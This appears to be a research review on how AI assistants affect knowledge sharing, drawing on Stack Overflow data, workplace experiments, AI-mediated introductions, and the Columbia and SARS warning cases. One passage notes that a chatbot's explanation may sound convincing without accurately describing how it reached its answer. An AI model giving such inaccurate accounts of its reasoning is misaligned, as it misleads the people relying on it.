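In the previous model, people get their first readings without effort. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens when finding things out takes effort. In one example, a software engineer tracks down a rare fault. The main reward is a working system, but the engineer also learns something that could help many other developers. If an AI supplies the fix, the engineer has less reason to investigate, and the other developers may never get the lesson.

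The model divides knowledge into general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. A person's effort produces both, but people decide how much effort to make based only on what the specific knowledge is worth to them, without counting the benefit to everyone else from the general knowledge they add. The AI gives accurate specific advice, and in the basic version of the model it adds nothing to general knowledge.

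General knowledge also goes out of date. Its precision X, which is higher when people are less uncertain, changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X_{t+1} = 1/(X_t + λE_t) + Σ²

E_t is everyone's combined effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes each period. More accurate AI advice reduces effort, so general knowledge falls. Because specific knowledge is worth less when general knowledge is poor, people then have even less reason to make an effort.

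Whether this continues until nothing is left depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Settles at one positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate |
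| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high if it starts high enough, otherwise falls to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero from any starting point |

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge with the effort people choose to make. When general knowledge (X) is already low, the effort needed is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. The two exponents are equal when the elasticity is 4. Suppose X falls to a hundredth of its former level, so that the effort needed falls to one ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people make falls only to a hundredth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. If the elasticity is 6, it falls to a millionth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

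In the model, each person is better off following good AI advice and saving the effort, but others later inherit less general knowledge. Under a mild technical condition, some level of AI accuracy is therefore best in the long run, and any improvement beyond it leaves people worse off. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and they also raise the level of AI accuracy at which knowledge collapses.

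In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same. All learners live for one period and respond to the same reward, and nobody's main activity is producing general knowledge. Real societies have older people who teach what they learned over decades and don't do it for the reward that AI takes away. Robbins's example is the grandmother. Anthropologists have used grandmothers' role in raising and providing for children to explain why humans live so long. Even a few such people would add some general knowledge when everyone else had stopped.

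Robbins's objection rules out a total collapse of general knowledge, but not a decline. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that general knowledge can't fall to zero if AI produces a steady flow of it, as it can in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answers. A steady flow from experienced people would have the same effect. At low levels, the knowledge that a flow can maintain is proportional to the flow's square root, so a flow 1% as large would still maintain about 10% as much knowledge. But more accurate advice still lowers the long-run level of general knowledge in this version of the model.

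### When errors return as training data

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask whether errors could keep growing as they pass between people and AI. In their model, people pass errors on to each other, an AI adds its own, and the AI then retrains on the average error in society. All errors eventually die out if

(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)A + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

A is how strongly the network amplifies errors, for example through resharing, and δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round. People get a share μ of their information from AI, and a filter removes a share κ of the AI's error before it reaches them.

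Suppose A is 1.1 and δ is 0.2. Without AI, the left side is 0.88, so errors die out. If people get half their information from an unfiltered AI, it falls to 0.84. If A is 1.5 instead, errors grow without AI (1.2) but die out if people get 60% of their information from it (0.96). Using the AI lowers the left side because, in this model, friends amplify errors while the AI only averages them.

By this formula, AI can never destabilize a network that was stable without it. The left side is a weighted average of the network's own value, (1 − δ)A, and the AI's, (1 − δ)(1 − κ), and the second is below 1 if people catch any errors. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that greater use of AI requires stronger filtering even where the network would be stable without it. In those cases, the paper's formula for the minimum filtering gives a negative number, so none is needed.

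Filtering could still be worthwhile. Bos and Bosi also consider an AI that makes the same error in every round instead of retraining. People's errors then persist at a steady level. With A at 1.1 and δ at 0.2, their average error is 38% of the AI's if they get a tenth of their information from it, and 71% if they get half. Segregation makes errors last longer within a group but doesn't change whether they eventually die out.

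### The questions that left Stack Overflow

The best-documented change in how people share knowledge since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that visits and new questions had fallen by March 2023, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well. Newer users accounted for most of the decline. Activity in Reddit's developer communities showed no sign of falling, which the researchers attributed to stronger social bonds there.

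The decline has since become far larger. These figures are from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026):

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number had already fallen by 39% in the six years before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and many users had complained of hostile moderation. It then fell by another 41% in 2023 alone. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) says that AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause, and notes that Yahoo Answers closed in 2021. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) accounts for other causes by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT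 should not have affected.

The counts leave out deleted questions, so they probably understate the fall. They also measure only new questions. People can still read millions of old answers, and AI systems have learned from them.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, to find out what kind of knowledge people had stopped sharing. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions declined mainly on topics that Stack Overflow had already covered thoroughly, where AI also had the most material to learn from.

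Han and colleagues conclude that more complex knowledge persists, but the number of advanced questions can fall steeply even as their share rises. Stack Overflow received about 108,600 questions in November 2022 and 3,300 in December 2025. If the shares for Python were typical of the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 a month to 1,800.

A more hopeful result has the same problem. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Sharma and Li found that questions combining technical topics in a new way rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,670 extra questions a month. Such questions are the closest thing on the site to a link between separate fields. But the study's data end in 2023, and the whole site received only 1,442 questions in July 2026.

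### Does effort fall as the model assumes?

Stack Overflow fits the knowledge-collapse model in one respect, since people stopped contributing to a public resource when they could get private help. But the model is about the effort people put into learning, and someone who no longer posts questions may be learning as much as before. A programmer who gets a quick fix from a chatbot might spend the afternoon on a harder problem and tell colleagues about it. So the site's figures can't show whether the elasticity of effort is above or below 4, and none of the studies discussed here measures it.

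There is better evidence that people respond in different ways. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared Stack Overflow users who had mainly asked questions before ChatGPT with users who had mainly answered them. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the askers posted fewer questions but more answers. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and the people who had asked the questions accepted a smaller share of them. The regular answerers asked as many questions as before, increasingly about new topics, but posted significantly fewer answers.

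These results support Robbins's point that people differ, but they also suggest a limit to it. The regular answerers were the site's nearest equivalent to Robbins's grandmothers, and they contributed less too. They may have been just as willing to help but found fewer questions to answer. If so, experienced people can't keep up the supply of public knowledge on their own, because they need others to ask questions.

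### What if the ties change too?

In the aggregator model, someone who starts relying on AI listens less to everyone else, by the same proportion for each person. An engineer who gives the AI a weight of 0.2 gives 20% less weight to close colleagues and 20% less to the other department. The ties between people don't otherwise change. The questions Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues list for future work include changing networks, competing AI systems, and people who choose how much to rely on each system.

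To see how much this assumption matters, suppose the engineers stop listening to the other department because the AI already covers what that department knows. They give a weight of 0.8 to their own department and 0.2 to the AI. The consensus then equals the minority's share of the training weight.

| Majority's share of the training weight | Consensus if ties between departments survive | Consensus if they disappear |
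|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.132 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.209 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.338 | 0.50 |

With a share of 75%, losing the ties leads to the right answer, because the AI is then the only link between the departments and it weights them correctly. With the other two shares, the errors get larger, because the engineers have no other way to learn what the other department thinks. So the ties between groups matter most when the AI's training weights the groups wrongly, which may be hard for anyone in either group to notice.

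Evidence on how ties change in practice is mixed. In the workplace experiments, employees with AI kept up their email conversations at one set of companies and gained contacts at another. *Coding Alone?* examines GitHub, where programmers share and review code, and finds that their public participation fell relative to the amount of work they produced. Contacts across project boundaries and with new people fell less sharply. If that pattern is general, people give up familiar contacts faster than the ones that bridge groups, and the model's assumption that both kinds shrink equally would be wrong.

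Keeping every tie would not always improve what a group learns, either. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) studies people who decide one after another and can see some of the earlier decisions. Suppose three engineers judge in turn whether a part is faulty. Each has a test that is right 90% of the time, faulty and sound parts are equally common, and an undecided engineer calls the part sound. If the second engineer can't see the first one's verdict, the third sees two independent verdicts, combines them with a test of their own and is right 97.2% of the time.

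If the second engineer can see the first verdict, the third is right only 93.6% of the time. Whenever the first engineer calls the part sound, the second agrees regardless of their own test result, so the third learns nothing from the second verdict. If everyone consults the same AI before giving an opinion, their opinions could likewise fail to reflect their own evidence.

But Noguchi and colleagues also find that more links are better when some people have very strong evidence. Suppose many engineers in a row have called the part sound, and then one who has seen all their verdicts calls it faulty. The others can infer that this engineer has decisive evidence. They could not infer this if the engineer had decided without seeing the earlier verdicts.

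## Can AI itself carry ideas between groups and make introductions?

Suppose A reads B's email about the gasket, remembers a colleague who is struggling with a vibrating pump, and tells her what B wrote. To do this well, A has to know who is working on what and explain B's remark in terms the colleague can use. A may also have to vouch for B, since the colleague has never met B, and leave out B's family news. If the colleague has more questions, A can introduce her to B. An AI that did all this could help far more people than A can. A company with 100 teams has 4,950 pairs of teams, and most of those pairs probably have nobody like A and B to connect them.

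### What human brokers cost

Many brokers are less generous than A. Network researchers call a broker who keeps contacts apart and benefits from the gap a *tertius gaudens* (Latin for "the third who enjoys"), and one who brings them together a *tertius iungens* ("the third who joins"). Burt found that brokers had better-rated ideas, which suggests why someone might prefer to keep people apart, since A looks inventive only as long as A's colleagues don't hear from B directly. By contrast, the results of Obstfeld's study of automotive engineers favoured the joiners.

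*Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks* (Long, Cunningham and Braithwaite, 2013) reviewed 24 articles on brokers and found several other drawbacks. In a study of 182 work groups at a telecommunications company, leaders who acted as go-betweens could slow the flow of information and make their groups less productive. A study of 35,400 inventors found that brokers can generate innovative ideas, but their presence can hamper the spread of those ideas. People who hold specialized knowledge for others can also become overwhelmed by requests.

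AI could avoid much of this. It can answer a thousand people at once, it can't earn a promotion by keeping A's colleagues away from B, and it doesn't take its contacts to another firm. But a company that earns money from every question gains when people return to its AI instead of asking each other.

### Finding the right person

*Interactive Graph Visualization and Teaming Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that looks for collaborators who know what a researcher doesn't, rather than for similar people. One AI agent uses the researcher's publications and stated needs to work out what expertise they lack. Another ranks the candidates and gives reasons for each. The system also displays the shortest chain of co-authors between the researcher and a candidate, so the user can see who might be able to introduce them.

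*DeepConnect* (2026) presents a similar tool for finding collaborators in other fields. Users can rehearse the first conversation with a simulated version of a potential collaborator, which the tool bases on that person's publications and labels as a simulation. This could help someone who is afraid of asking a stupid question.

AI can probably do this part of the job better than human brokers already, at least for knowledge that people have written down, because no human has read everything that thousands of researchers have published. But B never published anything about the gasket and mentioned it only once, in an email to A.

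### Translating between specialisms

The best evidence that AI can replace a go-between comes from the Procter & Gamble experiment. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, reports on 791 employees who spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then rated the proposals.

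| How people worked | Average quality, compared with working alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| In pairs, no AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| In pairs, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did at least as well on average as pairs without it. Technical staff who worked alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and the more balanced proposals were no worse in quality.

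AI may even have blended the two views better than a human partner did. Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either mostly technical or mostly commercial, and the researchers think this depended on which partner dominated. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the two.

Having a colleague still seemed to help. Only pairs with AI were clearly more likely than people working alone without it to produce a proposal in the top 10%, although the evidence that they did better than individuals with AI is weaker (p = 0.06). People were also better at picking their best idea without AI. Everyone began with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people using AI and 20% expected by chance. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that AI tends to agree with people, whereas a colleague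 may object. People using AI still chose better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

Most participants didn't know their partners, and they met online for a single day. The experiment measured proposals and emotions, not whether partners kept in touch. Someone who worked alone with AI got much of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed, but didn't get to know that colleague. The experiment also tested whether AI could supply another profession's point of view, which it can learn from public text. It didn't test whether AI could pass on something a particular engineer had recently found out.

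### How far the translation reaches

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could help people do the work of another occupation at a large British firm, which *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) identifies as the financial technology company IG. The task was to plan and then write an article for the company's website. Web analysts did this regularly, marketing specialists did related work, and data scientists and software developers did nothing like it. The researchers randomly gave some people in each group the company's own AI tools.

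| Task, with AI | Marketing specialists | Data scientists and developers |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the article | About as good as web analysts | About as good as web analysts |
| Write the article | About as good as web analysts | Worse |

Interviews suggested that the technical staff fell behind because they often made the AI's text worse by editing it as if it were technical documentation. They shortened it too much for search engines, cut what they saw as "marketing spin" and removed calls to action. One data scientist admitted not understanding what the AI was doing and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

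The two experiments' results are fairly compatible. Procter & Gamble's employees wrote proposals rather than finished products, and both departments worked on the same brands, so they were probably closer to each other than IG's developers were to its marketers. AI models write much better now, but better drafts alone wouldn't have stopped the developers from deleting the parts they disliked. A marketer sitting next to them could have explained what those parts were for. The developers could have asked the AI too, but only if they had suspected the parts had a purpose.

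This matters for informal brokerage because groups need a go-between most when they have little in common. The American Association for Physician Leadership's account of the research adds that departments such as marketing and product development also differ in budgets and power. Translation alone doesn't settle who will pay for a shared project.

### When the algorithm needs a broker

AI can also create a gap that people have to bridge. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police as they introduced a learning algorithm that predicted crimes. The police assigned intelligence officers to explain its predictions to police managers. This assignment made the officers formal brokers, but they faced much the same problems as informal ones.

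At first the officers acted as messengers. The system showed predictions as coloured squares on a map, and they copied every prediction into a long list, which the managers found useless. Then they became interpreters. They asked the managers what they needed, cut the list from about 28 predicted times to five, and added details such as outdated locks or possible suspects. But they couldn't find out why the algorithm had made a prediction. When one officer pointed out that it predicted car burglaries where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

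In the end they became "curators", in the study's terms. They largely set the algorithm aside and gave the managers their own judgments, based on police records and a simpler tool they could understand. The managers usually followed this advice and never learned that its source had changed. Meanwhile, burglaries in the station's area had fallen by 47% in a year. The managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, though the fall may have had nothing to do with the algorithm or the officers.

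The officers' advice may well have been better than the predictions. Still, the managers could no longer tell whether the algorithm worked, and the data scientists didn't learn what was wrong with it. Unlike this system, a chatbot can give reasons in plain language when users ask, which may make a human interpreter less necessary. But its explanation may be convincing without accurately describing how it reached the answer.

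### Trust and discretion

A broker can also vouch for people. If A recommends B and B's advice ruins a pump, A's colleague will trust A less. A therefore has a reason to recommend people carefully, which gives the colleague a reason to listen. An AI can list the pumps B has repaired, and people may come to rely on its suggestions if they usually turn out well, but it has no friendship with the colleague to lose. None of the experiments above tested whether people take a stranger more seriously when an AI recommends them.

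Discretion is hard to automate. A can guess that B wouldn't mind others hearing about the gasket but would mind them hearing a complaint about B's manager in the same email, even though B marked neither as confidential. An assistant that uses only documents the person asking is allowed to open will avoid the most obvious leaks, but it can't tell A's colleague about the gasket, because B wrote only to A. If it uses everybody's email, B may stop mentioning such things. The assistant could ask B for permission first, which would take B a few seconds and might start a conversation. Human brokers also misjudge what they may repeat, so it is fairer to compare the assistant with them than with perfect discretion.

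### Ninety minutes in the same room

Knowing about someone doesn't mean you will work with them. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, tested whether meeting in person makes collaboration more likely. In 2012, 402 people, most of them researchers at Harvard and its affiliated hospitals, attended one of three evening events about grants for medical imaging. Each night, the organizers randomly divided the attendees among four rooms. For 90 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped.

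Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, and they could already search an online directory of Harvard researchers. Even so, two people who had been in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together (0.28% per pair, up from 0.16%). An AI that only tells people who knows what would give them much the same information as the booklet and directory, so there is reason to doubt that it would be enough.

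The 75% estimate is uncertain, with plausible values from 4% to 112%, and the Innovation Growth Lab points out that it is based on a fairly small number of collaborations. A room of 34 people contains 561 pairs, so an increase of 0.12 percentage points means about two thirds of an extra joint application per room. Each person spent an hour and a half there, so each extra application took about 75 hours of researchers' time. That may be worthwhile for a $50,000 grant, but an AI that could choose better pairs might reduce that time substantially.

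*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed people from the same event for six years and compared 15,817 pairs, using electronic badges that had recorded who interacted with whom. Scientists who interacted wrote 1.2 more papers together when they had some interests in common. Pairs in the same field wrote about one fewer paper together and cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. Scientists also picked up the most new topics from people whose interests overlapped moderately with their own. This resembles the LinkedIn result, where the most useful new contacts shared some contacts with the member, but not too many.

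In the short run, however, Boudreau and colleagues found the strongest effect among pairs in the same clinical area. Lane and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a pair have in common matters more for collaborations that start soon after a meeting. A company that judges an introduction programme after three months may therefore favour pairs who are too alike.

A computer can also choose which people to introduce based on what their connection would add to the network. *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at the University of Florida in which researchers randomly selected some research communities. In each, they looked for two people who hadn't recently worked together and whose link would most shorten the average path between members, then offered the pair money to collaborate.

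In the ten-person example, the average path between two people is 1.89 steps long. If A meets one of B's colleagues, as a friend-of-friend algorithm might suggest, the average falls to 1.78. If one of A's colleagues meets one of B's, it falls to 1.71, and the groups would stay connected even if A or B left. The Florida method would choose the second link, but those two people have no common contact to vouch for them, which is presumably one reason for the money.

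### Sending an AI to meet people first

Some dating services already let AI versions of their users talk to each other and then recommend whom to meet. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested how well such conversations predict real ones. The study used recorded video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. Each of 710 people was given an AI "twin" built from their questionnaire answers and excerpts of their other calls. The twins held 5,680 simulated conversations for 355 pairs who had really met.

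| Basis for predicting how much a pair liked each other | Correlation with their real ratings |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.24 |
| Simulated conversation between the twins | 0.28 |
| Model reading the real conversation | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires and each person's past ratings | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.28 is modest, but the simulated conversations predicted almost as well as the real ones, and they contained some information that questionnaires and past ratings did not. The correlation disappeared when the researchers substituted another pair's simulated conversation. Training the twins to sound more like their owners made the predictions worse. When the twins themselves judged which of two people had liked the other more, they were right in only 53–54% of pairs, which is close to guessing.

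*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It models each person as a list of attributes and compares meeting a few people in person with letting AI copies of people search a large pool. Once personalities are complex enough, meeting just two people in person gives a better expected match than the AI search, however large the pool.

Introductions at work may be easier, because they often depend on only one or two attributes. If someone needs advice from a person who has fixed a vibrating pump, it hardly matters whether the two share a sense of humour. People in the recorded calls also rated their partners about 6 out of 7 on average. If most strangers get on, it is more useful to find people with relevant knowledge to share than to predict who will like each other.

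Few tests of AI introductions measure lasting ties. Ye and colleagues measured liking after one call, and *DeepConnect* relied on case studies and users' opinions. We don't know whether people introduced by AI are still in touch a year later. Researchers could find out by building on Lane and colleagues' study. They could have an AI choose who shares a room at half of a series of events, assign rooms at random at the other half, and then count participants' joint work over several years.

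### Designs that leave room for people

An assistant could name a person when it answers a question. For example, it could tell A's colleague how to fix the pump and add that B's department had the same fault last winter. This should preserve ties better than an answer alone, but the evidence is indirect. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports that employees with an assistant at a European firm gained contacts, but nobody has shown that this happened because the assistant named colleagues. Naming people could also overwhelm them. If 1,000 people a month ask about pumps and 5% write to B, B gets 50 extra messages. An assistant could spread these among several people who know about pumps, which a human go-between with only one contact can't do.

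Random introductions have the best evidence, since the Harvard event was a real experiment and Lane and colleagues followed its effects for years. But the researchers at the event met face to face and had a grant to apply for, unlike two employees paired for an online chat by a weekly message.

The evidence on shared AI workspaces comes mainly from artificial settings. Chow and colleagues found that people were more willing to ask a colleague for help when the colleague could see their exchange with the AI. KU School of Business' *Human-AI interactions stimulate coordination among co-workers and improve team performance, study finds* describes a laboratory experiment in which teams of three ran a simulated factory for ten rounds, and the AI's recommendations gave them something to discuss. But these people were already on the same team. A workspace that only A's group can see might strengthen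 ties within the group without B ever seeing a question.

An assistant could also help by sometimes sending a question to a person instead of answering it. The person asking would have to wait longer and might get a worse answer, so a company would need to choose those questions carefully. Good candidates would be questions about another group's recent experience, where the AI has little information and the reply might include something nobody thought to ask about. Discussing an experiment that compared texting a chatbot with texting a person, Fisher makes the related point in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that a person might invite you to a study session or a volleyball game, where you meet other people.

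## What would weaker informal channels mean for resilience and oversight?

B's remark about the gasket could save A's department a month of work. People have used similar informal contacts to pass on worries about a damaged spacecraft and an unknown disease. If AI leads to fewer such exchanges, institutions might notice dangers later. The argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions learn of some problems through informal contacts.
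2. AI intermediaries reduce those contacts.
3. Formal channels, such as inspections and required reports, don't make up for the loss.
4. Warnings therefore arrive later or not at all.

None of the studies discussed here follows the whole chain from an organization adopting AI to a warning coming too late, so the link between them is an inference, no more certain than its weakest premise. For now, that is probably the claim that AI reduces contacts, because employees who received AI assistants in experiments kept answering as many email conversations or even gained contacts. The claim that institutions learn through informal contacts has better support, but the two best-documented cases are more complicated than they first appear.

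### The requests for pictures of Columbia

On 17 January 2003, the day after the space shuttle Columbia took off, engineers reviewing the launch film saw that a large piece of foam had hit its left wing. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later traced three requests for these images.

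| Day of the flight | Who asked | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to request military images |
| 6 | Bob White, a manager at a NASA contractor | Lambert Austin, a NASA manager, by phone |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in his own engineering department, by email |

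Austin and Hale each phoned a contact at the Defense Department, although neither was the official responsible for such requests. The military started working out how to take the pictures. Then Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about the calls and asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. She never asked the team analysing the damage, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

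The engineers took this as a refusal of Rocha's request, though it was partly a response to Hale's call. A manager had told them that NASA would seek images only if they had a "mandatory need", which they couldn't prove without the images.

Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board later asked NASA what it could have done if it had discovered the damage early. NASA found that it could have had another shuttle ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the means to clean their air.

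Informal contacts did take the engineers' concern from NASA to the military in less than a week. But a lack of information was not the main problem, because the managers knew about the strike and didn't think it was dangerous. On the second day of the flight, the group that spotted the strike emailed a report and video clips to hundreds of people, and Ham's team discussed it at its meetings.

They thought so partly because of another informal contact. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they knew and trusted, told them early on that any damage would only mean repairs after landing. He was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but not on the carbon panels at the front of the wing, where the foam had done the fatal damage. CAIB found that managers got much of their information through informal channels, which kept relevant analysis from reaching them. It also listed an informal chain of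 command among the practices that had harmed safety at NASA.

The case only partly supports the first premise, because informal contacts carried both a correct warning and a mistaken reassurance. The reassurance came from someone with easier access to the people in charge.

### A question in a teachers' chatroom

An informal warning got further in February 2003. In *Teachers.Net Chatroom Exchange Reveals SARS Outbreak*, Strommen, who taught primary school in California, describes how it began in an online chatroom for teachers that she sometimes visited. One evening a man in Guangzhou, China, whom she had chatted with a couple of times, asked whether she had heard of the terrible sickness there. She emailed Stephen Cunnion, an epidemiologist who had once been her neighbour in Hawaii. On 10 February he posted her message on ProMED, an email list about disease outbreaks, and asked whether anyone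 knew more.

The disease was SARS, which went on to kill nearly 800 people. *Early inklings about SARS* (2003) notes that ProMED carried the news a day before China's health ministry first informed the World Health Organization (WHO). The chain depended on a near-stranger and an old neighbour, and the message was short enough to pass through both without losing anything important.

Strommen believes the post prompted the WHO's formal inquiry, but other warnings were arriving at the same time. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004) reports that the WHO's Beijing office also received an email about the outbreak on 10 February. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* records that the government of Guangdong, the province around Guangzhou, had informed Beijing two days earlier. The ProMED post, *Pneumonia* (Cunnion and Soo, 2003), includes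 a statement that Hong Kong's health department had already contacted Guangdong. The chatroom exchange may therefore have brought the official report forward by very little, or not at all.

Rumours can also be hard to judge. The email to the WHO mentioned more than 100 deaths, while China officially reported five. Nobody outside the country could easily tell how far the email's figure was too high or the official one too low.

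In late November 2002, eleven weeks before Cunnion's post, an automated Canadian system called GPHIN, which scans news reports, picked up accounts of a flu outbreak in China. The WHO asked China about them twice in December and received a detailed reply that the cases matched the usual seasonal pattern. Heymann and Rodier, both WHO officials, think Guangdong probably had outbreaks of influenza and SARS at the same time. If so, the reply may have been accurate about influenza but contained nothing about SARS.

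Still, the chatroom exchange shows how an AI that answers in a person's place could delay a warning. The man in Guangzhou was frightened and wanted information, and his question happened to contain news that Strommen could pass on. Today he might ask a chatbot instead. It could give him sensible advice about fever and masks, but the news wouldn't reach Strommen or Cunnion through his question.

The company running the chatbot would receive his question, perhaps along with thousands of similar ones from the same city. That could be a much earlier and stronger signal than one message to a teacher. But it would help only if the company looked for such patterns, had permission to use private conversations this way, and told a health authority what it found.

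### Acquaintances and evacuation

Individual cases can't show how often acquaintances help, but disaster researchers have looked for broader patterns. In *How Social Ties Influence Hurricane Evacuation Behavior*, Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues (2018) used Facebook data on more than 900,000 people in areas hit by three hurricanes in 2017 and inferred from location data who had left before the storm.

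People with the most friends of friends were about twice as likely to evacuate before Hurricane Harvey as those with the fewest, and 3.5 times as likely before Hurricane Irma. The researchers use the number of friends of friends to measure bridging ties. The odds of evacuating were about 40% lower for people with the most direct friends than for those with the fewest. One explanation is that distant contacts offer somewhere to go and pass on warnings, while a large local circle makes staying feel safer.

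The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. The number of separate friend groups, another measure of bridging ties, gave a different result. Before Irma, people with the most groups were much less likely to evacuate. People with more friends usually have more friends of friends too, so the two effects can be hard to separate in an equation that includes both. People with wide networks may also travel more or have more money for a hotel. Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues found correlations and didn't observe whether anyone heard a warning from a friend.

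Other research is also mixed. *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters*, a review, cites one study in which people with fewer social ties were less likely to evacuate before Hurricane Katrina, but another in which medically fragile people were less likely to leave before Hurricane Irene if they had strong family support. *Social Capital and Hurricane Warning Response* (2021) describes findings on how people respond to warnings as inconsistent.

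The clearest example of people replacing a failed formal channel involves strong ties. *Social capital and community resilience in disaster contexts* examined Colombian communities where official warning devices failed and residents passed on alerts through networks built on trust and direct communication. Neighbours like these are the most likely to keep talking even if their weaker ties fade.

Hurricanes also differ from SARS in that forecasters announce them to everyone days in advance, so acquaintances mainly affect whether people act on the warning. The argument about AI mostly concerns dangers that nobody has announced yet.

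### Would anything make up for lost contacts?

Formal channels performed badly in both cases from 2003. NASA's rules required Ham's team to meet every day, but it met only five times during the 16-day flight. At its 24 January meeting, the team dismissed the foam strike as a repair issue, and the official minutes didn't mention it. Safety representatives attended the meetings but rarely questioned anything. Some engineers later told the board they had feared ridicule if they raised contrary views about safety. China's official report to the WHO came almost three months after the first known infection.

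Institutions can turn an informal favour into a rule, though. After the accident, the board recommended photographing every shuttle in orbit as standard practice, so that no engineer would have to ask a contact for help. After SARS, the WHO's 192 member countries endorsed how its alert network had gathered information, including from media reports. But people usually write such rules after something has gone wrong, and informal contacts matter most for problems that no rule yet covers.

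AI could make up for some of the loss because it can search far more material than people could pass on by word of mouth. Between July 1998 and August 2001, GPHIN was the first to detect 56% of 578 outbreaks that the WHO later verified, according to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. It did this mostly from English-language material. According to *Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women*, the Chinese reports it found in November 2002 went untranslated. A current language model could translate them in seconds, but the WHO would still have needed an honest and complete answer from China.

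Informal networks also exclude people. Shuttle managers could easily talk to Schomburg, but many of the engineers who disagreed with him could not. A nurse in Guangzhou who spoke no English and knew nobody abroad could not have reached ProMED through a teachers' chatroom. An AI system that accepted reports in any language could allow such people to be heard.

An AI with search access to NASA's email could also have told Ham who wanted the images, since Rocha had sent his request the day before she cancelled the military's work. But the board criticized managers for asking who was requesting the images instead of whether the request made sense, and better search would not have made them consider that second question.

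AI search could make up for weaker informal contacts if it found enough of the problems that formal channels miss. Suppose an organization has 100 serious problems a year. Formal channels catch 80 of them, and informal contacts catch half of the remaining 20, so 10 go unnoticed. If AI halves the share that informal contacts catch, 15 go unnoticed. To bring that number back to 10, AI search would have to find a third of the 20 problems that formal channels miss. About 13 would then remain, and informal contacts would catch a quarter of those.

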